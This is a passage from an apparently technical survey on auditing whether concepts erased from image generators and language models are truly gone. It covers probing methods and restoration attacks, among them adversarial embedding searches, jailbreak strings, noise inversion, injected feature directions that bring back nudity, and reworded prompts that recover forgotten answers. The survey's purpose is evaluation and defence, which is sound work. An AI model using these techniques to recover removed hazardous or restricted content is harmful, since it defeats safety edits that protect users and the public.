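To build a horse probe, an auditor runs the image generator on many prompts, half of which produce horses, and saves the activation vector h from one layer at one step. She then trains a classifier on the saved vectors without changing the generator. The simplest version is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here p is the estimated probability that the picture contains a horse, w and b are the numbers training adjusts, and σ is a function that converts any score to a value between 0 and 1. She measures accuracy on vectors she kept out of training, where guessing would score 50%.

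A linear probe can completely miss information that the activations contain. Suppose the activations have only two entries. Horse pictures produce (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and other pictures produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A linear probe trained in the usual way gives all four vectors a probability of 50%. A probe with one hidden layer could separate them perfectly, because the product of the two entries is 1 for every horse picture and −1 for every other picture.

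### Did the probe read the property or learn it?

A larger probe brings the opposite risk, because it can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an older language model. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from its activations, choosing from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "horse" might always count as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

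| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a point on the real tags, but it also learned nearly all the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify words more easily from the first layer. Similarly, if every horse prompt contains the word "horse", a horse probe may only be detecting that word.

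*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions what the control task measures. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, ranked the probe worst in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper challenges the assumption that a model's activations can't contain random labels. If the activations identify each word, a probe can use them to look up that word's random tag. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right because a low score doesn't show what information the probe used.

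Researchers still use control tasks with current language models, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a chain of reasoning would work when patched back into a model. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUC gap of 0.284 in the LLaMA model and 0.263 in the Qwen model. A horse probe that reads individual image patches would need a similar control, because generated subjects are often in the centre.

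These controls protect against false alarms, and they favour small probes. An auditor checking a removal claim has more reason to worry about missing a concept that is still there. She should also try large probes and compare their results with those of the same probes trained on a generator that never learned horses.

### Hidden from one classifier, readable by another

A low probe score is even weaker evidence that a concept is gone if the model was trained to produce that score. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets without encoding the author's race, which they inferred partly from dialect. During training, a second classifier, the adversary, was trained to predict race from the network's activations, while the network was trained to make it fail. The adversary's final accuracy was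 49.0%, no better than guessing.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a new classifier with the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the earlier training. Without the adversary, it had been 64.5%. So the training had removed some of the information, but anyone who trusted the adversary's score would have thought it had removed all of it. With five adversaries at once, the new classifier still reached 54.8%.

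The text-encoder edit from Farashah and colleagues also trains against a second network, so the same caution applies. An auditor would have to train a new probe on the finished encoder.

A year later, Elazar co-wrote a critical reply, *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the experiments on gender and age. After adversarial training, new classifiers scored 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on held-out tweets from the same collection. On most other collections, accuracy fell to about 50%, though it was 55.1% for age in blog posts. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had mostly picked up accidental patterns in one sample of tweets. They did not retest race, so the gap between 49.0% and 56.0% is still a reason to be cautious about adversaries. But a horse probe that beats chance by a few points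 should also have to work on new kinds of prompts before it counts as evidence that the concept remains.

### Removing a property to see whether it matters

Even a selective probe that works on new data doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a grammatical property by deleting that information and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for the property, then removed the direction it relied on from every activation, using the same subtraction that AdaVD applies to value vectors at full strength. A new probe can usually find the property along another direction, so they repeated the two steps until a linear probe did no better than always choosing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

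BERT originally predicted about 94% of the words correctly in this test. The table shows what happened when the researchers edited its final layer.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always choosing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
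| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, so BERT was probably using it. BERT apparently did not rely on phrase boundaries at this point, even though a probe could read them well. The result for grammatical relations is much less clear because removing them deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and almost any deletion that large would severely damage the model.

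A finding that a concept is "unused" applies only to the task and layer the researchers tested. In the table, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and deleting information about where phrases end had no effect. When the researchers masked that word, the same deletion had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while deleting random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

Another experiment by Elazar and colleagues shows how an auditor who probes only the edited layer could wrongly conclude that a property is gone. They deleted coarse part of speech from a single layer, so that no linear probe could find it there, and then trained new probes on the later layers. When they edited any one of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual. The deletion had removed only the information a linear classifier could read, and the later layers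 converted some of what remained into a form the new probes could read.

Amnesic probing is less reassuring in a safety audit than in a study of grammar. If deleting the horse direction from an edited image generator doesn't change its pictures, the generator isn't using that direction for those prompts. But we would expect the same result if the edit had only disconnected the word "horse" from the concept.

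### Four kinds of evidence about one attention head

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) separates four claims that researchers often conflate when describing what an attention head does. The head is necessary if removing it harms the behaviour. Task information is decodable if a probe can read it from the head's output. Same-prompt repair means that restoring the original output fixes the damage. Cross-prompt transfer means that moving the output into a different prompt makes the model do what the first prompt asked for.

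Quirke's main example is the language model Qwen2.5-7B answering questions such as what time it will be some hours after a given time. Silencing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on other kinds of question was 0.486. Across task types, probes on the selected heads in this model identified the type with 77% to 91% accuracy. For the most important of the time heads, restoring the original output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% when it was restored only at the answer.

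The evidence so far suggests that this head holds the instruction to add or subtract. Quirke tested this by moving the head's output from an addition question into a matching subtraction question. The output carried over something general about the first prompt rather than the operation. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but the corresponding rise was 1.338 in a control where both questions asked for the same operation. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely.

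The failed transfers do not prove that the models lack a movable "add" state. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. To check the method, Quirke inserted a state already known to carry a task. This raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. The time question also specifies its operation, so the method may be too weak to override it.

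None of these models had undergone a safety edit, but a probe for horses could be misread in the same way. In an edited image generator, a head that carries only "large animal outdoors" might still distinguish horse prompts from others, and silencing it might spoil the picture. An auditor could test for this by copying the head's output from a horse prompt into a barn prompt, then copying its output from a cow prompt into the same barn prompt. If both made a horse equally likely to appear, the head would not be carrying information specific to horses.

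### Looking for the concept in the weights

Activations depend on the input, so a probe always leaves open what a different prompt would bring out. Weights are the same for every prompt. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for pieces of knowledge in the feed-forward layers of two language models, LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

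o = Σ mⱼvⱼ

The vectors vⱼ are part of the model's weights, and the input determines only the amounts mⱼ. Multiplying a vector by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. For one vector, the top tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand".

Each model has 352,256 of these vectors. The researchers filtered them with an automatic score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens expressed a single concept, and checked the best ones by hand. They then added noise to each remaining vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 "concept vectors", which form a benchmark called ConceptVectors.

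The table shows what several unlearning methods did to the vectors in LLaMA 2. Token overlap compares a vector's top 200 tokens before and after the edit, and cosine similarity compares its direction. The last two columns use BLEU to compare the edited model's answers with the original's, and a score of 1 means identical wording.

| Edit | Token overlap | Cosine similarity | Answers about the target | Answers about other concepts |
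|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, and DPO trains it to prefer other answers. Both changed the model's answers drastically but left the concept vectors almost untouched. They also did nearly as much damage to answers about other concepts, which means that much of the apparent forgetting was general disruption. MEMIT, which rewrites chosen feed-forward weights, changed the vectors more, and its effects were more specific to the target concept.

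Needle, the reference method used by Hong and colleagues, scrambles only the concept vector. After this edit, the model's answers about the target concept still overlapped substantially with its original ones. Hong and colleagues explain that other weights probably hold information about the same concept. They looked only at feed-forward layers and chose concepts that were unusually easy to locate, so their benchmark can show that an edit left some of a concept behind, but not that it removed all of it.

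An intact vector matters only if something can still activate it. For ten concepts, the researchers measured the vectors' average activation, mⱼ, while the model answered questions about them. It was 2.50 in the original model and 1.42 after DPO, so the edit had reduced the vectors' activation without erasing them. Adding an automatically generated jailbreak, a string of text designed to get past safeguards, raised the average to 2.92 in the edited model and 4.02 in the original. Jailbreaks therefore increase activation whether or not the model has been edited, but the increase in the edited model shows that its vectors had not been cut off.

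Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided the search problem by using networks small enough to read in full. They trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on", and the first-layer weights show which clauses a network encodes. They then applied three unlearning methods to one clause, tuning each method until the network no longer detected that clause.

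Two of the three methods, gradient ascent and subtracting the weight changes associated with learning the clause, barely changed the direction of the forgotten clause's weights. The cosine distance from the original weights was at most 0.017, where 0 means no change and 1 means no remaining similarity. Further training on other clauses often brought the forgotten one back. The third method trained a new network to imitate the old one without using examples of the target clause. Its cosine distance was about 1, and training on other clauses never brought the target back.

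Here, reading the weights correctly distinguished suppressed knowledge from knowledge that was probably absent. The distance of 1 would be weak evidence by itself, because a new network can store the same clause in different neurons, but the failed attempts to revive the knowledge make it more convincing. Nobody can yet read a full-sized image generator this way.

### A good detector can be a poor control

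Even when a probe or feature reliably detects horses, suppressing that feature to erase them often ruins the picture, according to *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some of those features respond almost entirely to one kind of object, so they can mark the patches where the model is drawing a horse.

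Existing methods multiply the horse feature by a negative number and rebuild the activation from the result. With one of them, SAeUron, 57% of the pictures had visible artifacts, such as grey blobs, compared with 2% from unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5. The median setting pushed 27.6% of activation values outside the range the model normally produces, which probably explains the artifacts.

Cassano and colleagues then used the same features only to locate the object, and replaced each marked patch's activation with one copied from an unmarked part of the same picture. Artifacts fell to 16.3%, and the object disappeared about as often as before (85.4% of pictures, compared with 87.2%). The features had located the object well enough, so the earlier problem came from using them to steer the model. A developer who suppresses a horse feature and gets a broken picture therefore hasn't shown that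 the feature detects something other than horses.

The 85.4% result depended on also replacing the patches next to the marked ones. When the researchers replaced only the marked patches, the object disappeared in 49.1% of pictures. Either the unmarked patches contained horse information that the feature did not detect, or later layers reconstructed the horse from its surroundings. In both cases, a patch with a negative reading could still help bring the horse back.

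All of these methods change activations during generation but not the model's weights, so they only suppress the object. The detector depends on the model still representing horses.

### Comparing a probe with an attention map

None of these studies measured attention statistics in the same edited models, so a comparison has to rely on how the edits work. In the earlier three-token example, lowering the logit for "horse" turned the attention map almost black but left more than half of the horse content in the layer's output, where a probe could still find it. Removing the content from the value vectors left the map unchanged but emptied the output, so a probe there would find nothing. In both cases, the probe would correctly show whether the horse content had reached the output, while the map would be misleading.

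The auditor also has to choose the right place to probe. Neither of those edits changes the text encoder, so a probe on the text vectors would identify "horse" perfectly after both. CLIP learned about horses separately from the image network, so that result wouldn't show whether the image network had lost the concept, just as a bright attention map doesn't show this after a value edit.

| Finding in the edited model | What it supports | What it leaves open | What the "horse" map could look like |
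|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds horses and beats its controls | The activations still distinguish horses on the tested inputs | Whether the model uses this, or can draw a horse | Dark, if the edit lowered attention to the word |
| A probe finds nothing | That type of probe can't read horses at that layer on those inputs | Other layers, more complex codes and other inputs | Bright, if the edit changed only the values |
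| A concept vector is unchanged | The edit left one stored piece of the concept in place | Whether any input can still activate it | Bright or dark, since the vector does not determine the map |
| A concept vector is destroyed | The edit removed one stored piece | Whether other weights hold the same knowledge | Bright or dark, for the same reason |

An unchanged concept vector is the strongest of these findings against a claim of removal, if the vector has been shown to affect the model's output. The vector is stored in the weights, so the finding doesn't depend on which prompts the auditor chooses. An unchanged attention map is weaker evidence, because an edit to the values can change the output without changing the map.

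A dark attention map and a negative probe may not be independent evidence that a concept is gone. If the edit reduced attention to "horse", the map would darken and less information about horses would reach the layer's output, which could by itself lower the probe's score.

A probe has a clear advantage over attention maps because it works without the concept's name in the prompt. An auditor can add noise to real photographs of horses, run the edited network on them with an empty prompt, and train a new probe on its activations. With an empty prompt, there is no "horse" map to inspect. Because the photographs contain horses, even a random network would pass some of that information along, so the probe's score is meaningful only when compared with the score for a generator that never learned horses. A clearly higher score would show that the edited network still processes horses in a way it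 had to learn. However, a probe can't test whether the network can still draw a horse, which is a different ability from recognising one in a noisy photograph.

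## Do erased concepts come back when auditors try to restore them?

A restoration test checks directly whether an edited model can still draw the target. Auditors try to make it do so and count how often they succeed. A success does not necessarily show that the concept survived the edit, because every restoration test gives the model some help, and with enough help a model can produce things it never learned.

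### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues, who asked edited models to complete *Starry Night*, ran one of the broadest sets of restoration tests. They propose that an edit can work in two ways. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with how the prompt steers the picture, so the model draws something else but may keep the concept. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still steers the picture towards the target, but the edit has made the model unlikely to draw it, so the model draws something similar instead.

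Bayes' rule gives a compact way to write the difference:

p(picture | prompt) ∝ p(picture) · p(prompt | picture)

Destruction lowers the first factor on the right, which is how likely the model is to draw the picture without a prompt. Avoidance changes the second factor, which is how well the picture fits the prompt.

This distinction means that attention audits could be misleading. In a U-Net, the prompt affects the image only through cross-attention, so an edit that changes how the prompt steers the image may well change the attention map for "horse". The map could still look normal after an edit that destroys the concept but leaves the steering intact. The auditor would then see a larger change after the weaker kind of edit. This is a prediction, because Lu and colleagues did not record attention maps.

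They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten objects and three artistic styles. One of the methods, gradient ascent, trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely. Another, Task Vector, trains a copy of the model to draw the target more readily, then subtracts that change from the original weights. A third, STEREO, searches for inputs that bring the target back after an edit and trains the model against them.

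The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target. In the third test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model finished the picture. The last column shows how often the edited models could still draw other concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Search for a text embedding | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
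| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven edits look successful with ordinary prompts. But when auditors searched for a text embedding that would bring back the erased concept, the target reappeared in 71.2% of pictures after UCE and only 0.6% after gradient ascent.

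Lu and colleagues classed UCE and both versions of ESD as methods that avoid the concept rather than destroy it, because their targets came back under several kinds of test. Gradient ascent came closest to destruction. The other methods are harder to classify. RECE resisted an attack that optimises the prompt (7.2%) but not one that searches for an embedding. STEREO resisted both. When it finished pictures that the original model had started, the target appeared 3.2% of the time if the original model had run for five steps and 21.2% if it had run for ten.

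The methods that best resisted restoration also did the most damage. After gradient ascent, the model could draw other concepts recognisably only about half the time. Such damage also lowers scores on restoration tests, but it explains little of the result because 0.6% is far below 52.2%.

Of the two versions of ESD, ESD-x edits the cross-attention weights and ESD-u leaves them alone. In the embedding search, the target returned about half as often after ESD-u as after ESD-x. ESD-u was therefore harder to reverse, but it may also have been harder to see in an attention map because it didn't change those weights.

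The results of the noise test depend partly on how the software removes noise. Edited models almost never drew the target when this process was fully deterministic. With a standard sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step, the target appeared in 20.4% of pictures after ESD-x, 16.9% after UCE and 13.0% after ESD-u. A developer who tested only the deterministic setting would have overstated how well the edit suppressed the target. The researchers' test added even more noise and kept the best of 24 attempts per prompt, so the higher figures in the table partly reflect that selection.

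Their inpainting test is less informative than it first appears. They hid the centre of a picture of the target and had the edited models fill it in. A classifier then recognised the target in 62% to 69% of the pictures, compared with 78% for the original model. But the hidden square covered only about 19% of the picture, and the classifier saw the whole picture, so it could often have recognised the target from the part that was never hidden. They also used CLIP to score how well the filled-in area alone matched the target's name. The original model scored 29.5, compared with 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for Task Vector and 22.7 for STEREO.

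The published version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier steers the picture towards the target concept at every step. Lu and colleagues report that this revealed traces of the concept even in models that had resisted other tests. But the classifier had learned to recognise the concept in partly noisy pictures, so some of the recovered detail may have come from the classifier rather than the edited model.

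### Finishing a picture without a prompt

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues designed a related audit that removes the prompt. Deng and colleagues used this audit to compare existing erasure methods with their own, AVCE, which edits both cross-attention and self-attention.

The original model first generates a picture of the target. The software then adds noise to the picture, stopping after 60% of the steps that would turn it into pure noise, and the edited model removes that noise with an empty prompt. If the target returns, the edited model can still reconstruct it from a noisy picture.

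The audit gives two scores between 0 and 1. The Concept Confidence Score is a classifier's confidence that the finished picture shows the target, so a low score suggests removal. The Concept Retrieval Score compares the finished picture with the original model's picture, and Deng and colleagues treat a high score as evidence of removal. This contradicts their definition of the score as the similarity between the two pictures, which should be high when the concept has survived. The table follows their interpretation that a high score is evidence of removal.

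These results are for nudity in SDXL. The second column gives the range of success rates for three attacks that use adversarial prompts.

| Method | Attack success | Retrieval score (high means removed) | Confidence score (low means removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 81.3–89.4% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| AdvUnlearn | 66.3–78.5% | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| STEREO | 64.7–77.1% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| AVCE | 11.8–14.6% | 0.79 | 0.21 |

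Deng and colleagues conclude that a model can block adversarial prompts and still retain the concept. In their best example, an experiment on golf balls in Stable Diffusion 1.5, methods built to resist adversarial prompts blocked the attacks, but the audit still found the golf ball's visual features.

The SDXL results support that conclusion less strongly, because most attacks on AdvUnlearn and STEREO succeeded there, so finding the concept did not require a special audit. When the researchers tried to erase ten objects at once, neither method suppressed them. Ordinary prompts still produced a recognisable target in 69.3% of pictures after AdvUnlearn and 72.2% after STEREO, compared with 87.2% before any edit.

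The tables also give no audit scores for the original model or for a model that never learned the target, so a confidence of 0.65 is hard to interpret. A partly noisy picture of a golf ball contains its rough shape, and a model that had never seen a golf ball might still produce something round and white from it.

AVCE's audit scores warrant extra caution because Deng and colleagues used the audit's signal when training AVCE. Its resistance to the prompt attacks is more independent evidence, but they did not test attacks designed against AVCE or try to restore the concept by retraining. They also acknowledge that other tests of the network's internals might find traces that theirs missed.

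*M-ErasureBench* (2026) also tests edited models without naming the target. It works backwards from a picture of the target to find starting noise from which the edited model might redraw it. When the testers had access to the model's weights, the erased concept came back more than half the time in nearly every category, even with an empty prompt. This agrees with the earlier finding in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* that suitable starting noise exists for erased concepts. That search also began with a picture of the erased concept.

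### Adding a direction from the original model

Shi and colleagues tried to restore erased concepts by changing activations inside the edited network. They applied their method, SAE-Audit, to six erasure methods and 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

They began with pairs of prompts that described the same scene and differed only in the target, such as a cat in one and a dog in the other. They ran both prompts through the original and edited models and used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. They trained the autoencoder only on the original model, so the edit could not influence which features it found.

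For each feature, they calculated

V = (|μ| / s) · (1 − R)

where μ is the average difference between the cat and dog prompts in the original model, s is how much that difference varies, and R is the share of it that survives the edit, limited to between 0 and 1. If the average difference is 4, s is 2 and the edited model's difference is 1, then R is 0.25 and V is 1.5. If the edited model's difference is still 4, V is zero. A high score therefore marks a feature that reliably distinguished cats from dogs until the edit weakened it.

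The researchers combined 30 high-scoring features into a direction d, taking the size of each feature from the original model. They then added this direction to the edited model's activations while it generated a picture:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the activation and α sets the strength. The direction stayed the same for every test prompt and was built from different scenes than those used in the tests. As a control, they built a random direction by putting the same values on the same number of other features. They counted a concept as restored if the chosen direction beat the random one in a statistical test and by at least 20 percentage points.

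Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough usable pictures. The researchers tried two ways of choosing where to add the direction. One restored the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations, and the other restored it in 37. At least one of the two worked in 40 combinations, made up of 26 of the 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39 for styles and copyrighted content.

The table shows some of these better results, with the random control after the slash.

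| Concept | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Cat | 76% / 0% | 62% / 0% |
| Nudity | 59% / 5% | 77% / 0% |
| Seurat's style | 78% / 0% | 91% / 0% |
| Pikachu | 0% / 0% | 6% / 0% |
| Monet's style | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Cats also returned in 72% of pictures after *SPEED*, close to the rate for MACE, although the two edits should have affected the attention map very differently.

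The bicycle and Monet results do not reliably show either that UCE only suppressed bicycles or that it removed Monet's style. The detector found a bicycle in every test picture, but many of them showed repeated bicycle frames in place of the person the prompt asked for. Monet's brushwork returned when the researchers added a different direction, based on the average difference between whole activations rather than on a few features. The original failure to restore it therefore came at least partly from the choice of direction.

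The rates in the table are also optimistic, because the researchers had looked at results from the test scenes while developing the method. They later stopped changing the procedure for cats under UCE and generated new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none of 48 for the random control, a gain of 15 percentage points that fell below their threshold of 20. Three people judged another sample and found a cat in the scene the prompt described in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. In a small test of another erasure method on FLUX, the target appeared in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen direction and 8 of 48 with the random one.

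Shi and colleagues say that recovering a concept does not settle how much information about it remains after the edit. The direction comes from a model that can draw the concept, so it carries information about that concept. In a further test, the direction could make the concept appear even when the prompt did not mention it. The edited model may have kept its knowledge of bicycles, or it may have kept only the general ability to turn such a direction into a picture.

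The random control shows that an arbitrary disturbance of the same general kind rarely produces a bicycle, so the content of the direction matters. But the content would matter in either case, if the direction reactivated knowledge in the edited model or if it supplied knowledge the model lacked, so the control doesn't distinguish between them.

### Restoring a class the model never learned to label

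Experiments on image classifiers show that this problem can be serious. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on a vision transformer, an attention-based image classifier. They started with a model trained on a large, general collection of photographs and trained it further on two smaller sets with ten classes each.

They used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to the class the model should forget. Removing these features from the original model lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the others by less than one point. To test an unlearned model, they changed each feature's value to

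u + α(o − u)

where u is the value in the unlearned model and o is the value in the original. With α at 1, this would restore the original value exactly. They set α to 10. If a feature had a value of 3 in the original and 1 in the unlearned model, the test would therefore raise it to 21, which is far more than restoration.

For many unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten class rose from zero to nearly 100%. One model had unlearned birds by training on random labels, and its accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% whichever of three layers the researchers changed. They conclude that most methods only suppress a class and leave its features in the middle of the network.

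But nearly the same thing happened to a model they had retrained without birds, by returning to the network's earlier checkpoint and training it on the other nine classes. This model labelled no birds correctly before the intervention and 95.7% to 99.6% of them afterward. For gas pumps in the second set of pictures, the figure rose from zero to between 43.4% and 99.0%, depending on the layer.

Jang and colleagues explain that the network had kept features from its earlier general training. This is plausible because a network trained on a wide range of photographs would have learned a lot about birds. But the retraining included no pictures labelled "bird", so the network could not learn from it which features should lead to that label. The enlarged features may have made the activations so different from those of the other nine classes that the network chose "bird" by elimination.

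How much this matters depends on what the edit was supposed to remove. Failing the retrained model may be correct if the edit was meant to leave no layer able to distinguish birds from other things, but it is a false alarm if the edit was meant only to remove what the model learned from one set of bird photographs.

A failure to restore the forgotten class is also ambiguous. One method, EU-K, resets some of the network's layers, and the test restored none of the class at any of the three layers. Jang and colleagues call this effective deletion. But the reset layers may have learned to use their inputs differently, so that the original model's features no longer work the same way in them. The test could then fail even if information about birds remained in a form it does not detect.

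### How much help did the test give?

A successful restoration is stronger evidence that an edited model retained a concept when the test supplies less information about that concept. If an auditor copies all the last-layer activations from the original model into the edited model, the edited model will produce the original's output whatever the edit did to the earlier layers. At the other extreme, an ordinary prompt such as "a horse" supplies very little, so if the edited model then draws a horse, it must have retained the ability to draw one. Restoration tests fall between these extremes.

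An auditor can measure the effect of this help by giving the same help to a model that never learned the target. Suppose an edited generator turns half-finished pictures into horses 60% of the time. If a generator trained without horses does so 5% of the time, the edited model has almost certainly kept some knowledge of horses, but if that rate is 55%, the half-finished pictures explain most of the edited model's success. None of the image-generator studies above reports such a control.

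The control is harder to run for a test like SAE-Audit. An edited model shares most of its weights with the original, so a direction in one usually has a similar meaning in the other, but two generators trained separately need not use the same directions for the same things. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by training one generator on images without horses until it draws reasonably well, then training two copies of it further, one with horses and one without. The copies would probably share more of their directions, and the one trained without horses would be a fairer control.

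Failed attempts to restore a concept are even weaker evidence about whether the edit removed it, because another kind of test might succeed and a small number of attempts can miss a low success rate. SAE-Audit used at most 40 test pictures per combination. Even if all 40 fail, the true success rate for that one direction could still be about 7%, which is too high to ignore for a developer who expects millions of people to use the model.

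Auditors can also retrain the edited model and see how easily the concept returns. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues that most earlier audits focused on prompts and neglected the model's weights. According to Shi and colleagues, it found that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring back erased behaviour. Fine-tuning on pictures of the target gives the model a lot of information about it, so the useful measure is how quickly the model relearns the concept. An edited model that relearns horses much faster than a generator that never learned them has probably kept part of the concept.

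### Lost focus and forgotten answers

Auditors can try to restore an erased concept in a language model while giving the model very little help. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, studied six unlearning methods on three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their framework, UNPACT, deletes words from a question to measure how much each one contributes to the answer. People often hope to learn this from an attention map, but UNPACT does not use attention weights.

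For a word i in a question x, with answer y, the contribution is

C(i) = LP(x, y) − LP(x without i, y)

where LP is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If LP is −0.5 with the word and −1.7 without it, the contribution is 1.2, so the word supports the answer. The effect includes every route through the network, including those that an attention map misses.

The researchers identified the words that contributed most before and after unlearning, and counted the focus as unchanged if the two sets were similar enough. They separated the questions that the edited model still answered correctly from those it now got wrong. The first two data columns show how often the focus stayed the same for each group, averaged over the six methods. The last column, calculated from the first two, shows how much more common a change of focus was on the questions the model now got wrong.

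| Questions | Same focus, answer retained | Same focus, answer forgotten | Ratio for changed focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 69.6% | 35.4% | 2.1 |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% | 1.4 |
| WMDP, hazardous biology | 24.3% | 18.0% | 1.1 |

On the news questions, models that lost an answer had usually also stopped relying on the same words as before. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning seems to work by disrupting this focus, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. For example, when asked what pay rise health workers in Scotland had accepted, the original model answered 6.5% and the edited one answered 7%. The analysis compared the words that supported 6.5% with the words that supported 7%, and these could differ even if unlearning had not disrupted anything. When a model retained the answer, the analysis compared the words that supported the same answer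 before and after the edit.

The researchers then tested whether the edited models could still produce the forgotten answers. They changed only the wording of the questions, not the models' weights, and added no facts about the answers. On average, the models correctly answered 51.2% of the forgotten news questions and 30.7% of those about the books. A baseline method recovered 33.8% and 15.3%. Because the researchers tried several wordings, a few correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but luck is unlikely to explain correct answers to half of the open-ended questions about recent news.

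These results support the earlier point that even a perfectly faithful attention map would not show that a concept is gone. Deleting a word measures its influence much more directly than attention weights do. Deletion tests correctly showed that many edited models had stopped relying on the important words, yet about half of the forgotten news answers were still recoverable.

On WMDP, even the link between focus and forgetting almost disappears. The focus changed in 82.0% of the cases where the model lost the answer and in 75.7% of the cases where it kept the answer. An auditor who sees the focus change on one of these questions therefore learns almost nothing about whether the model can still answer it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format limits the possible answers and makes the model less dependent on particular words in the question.
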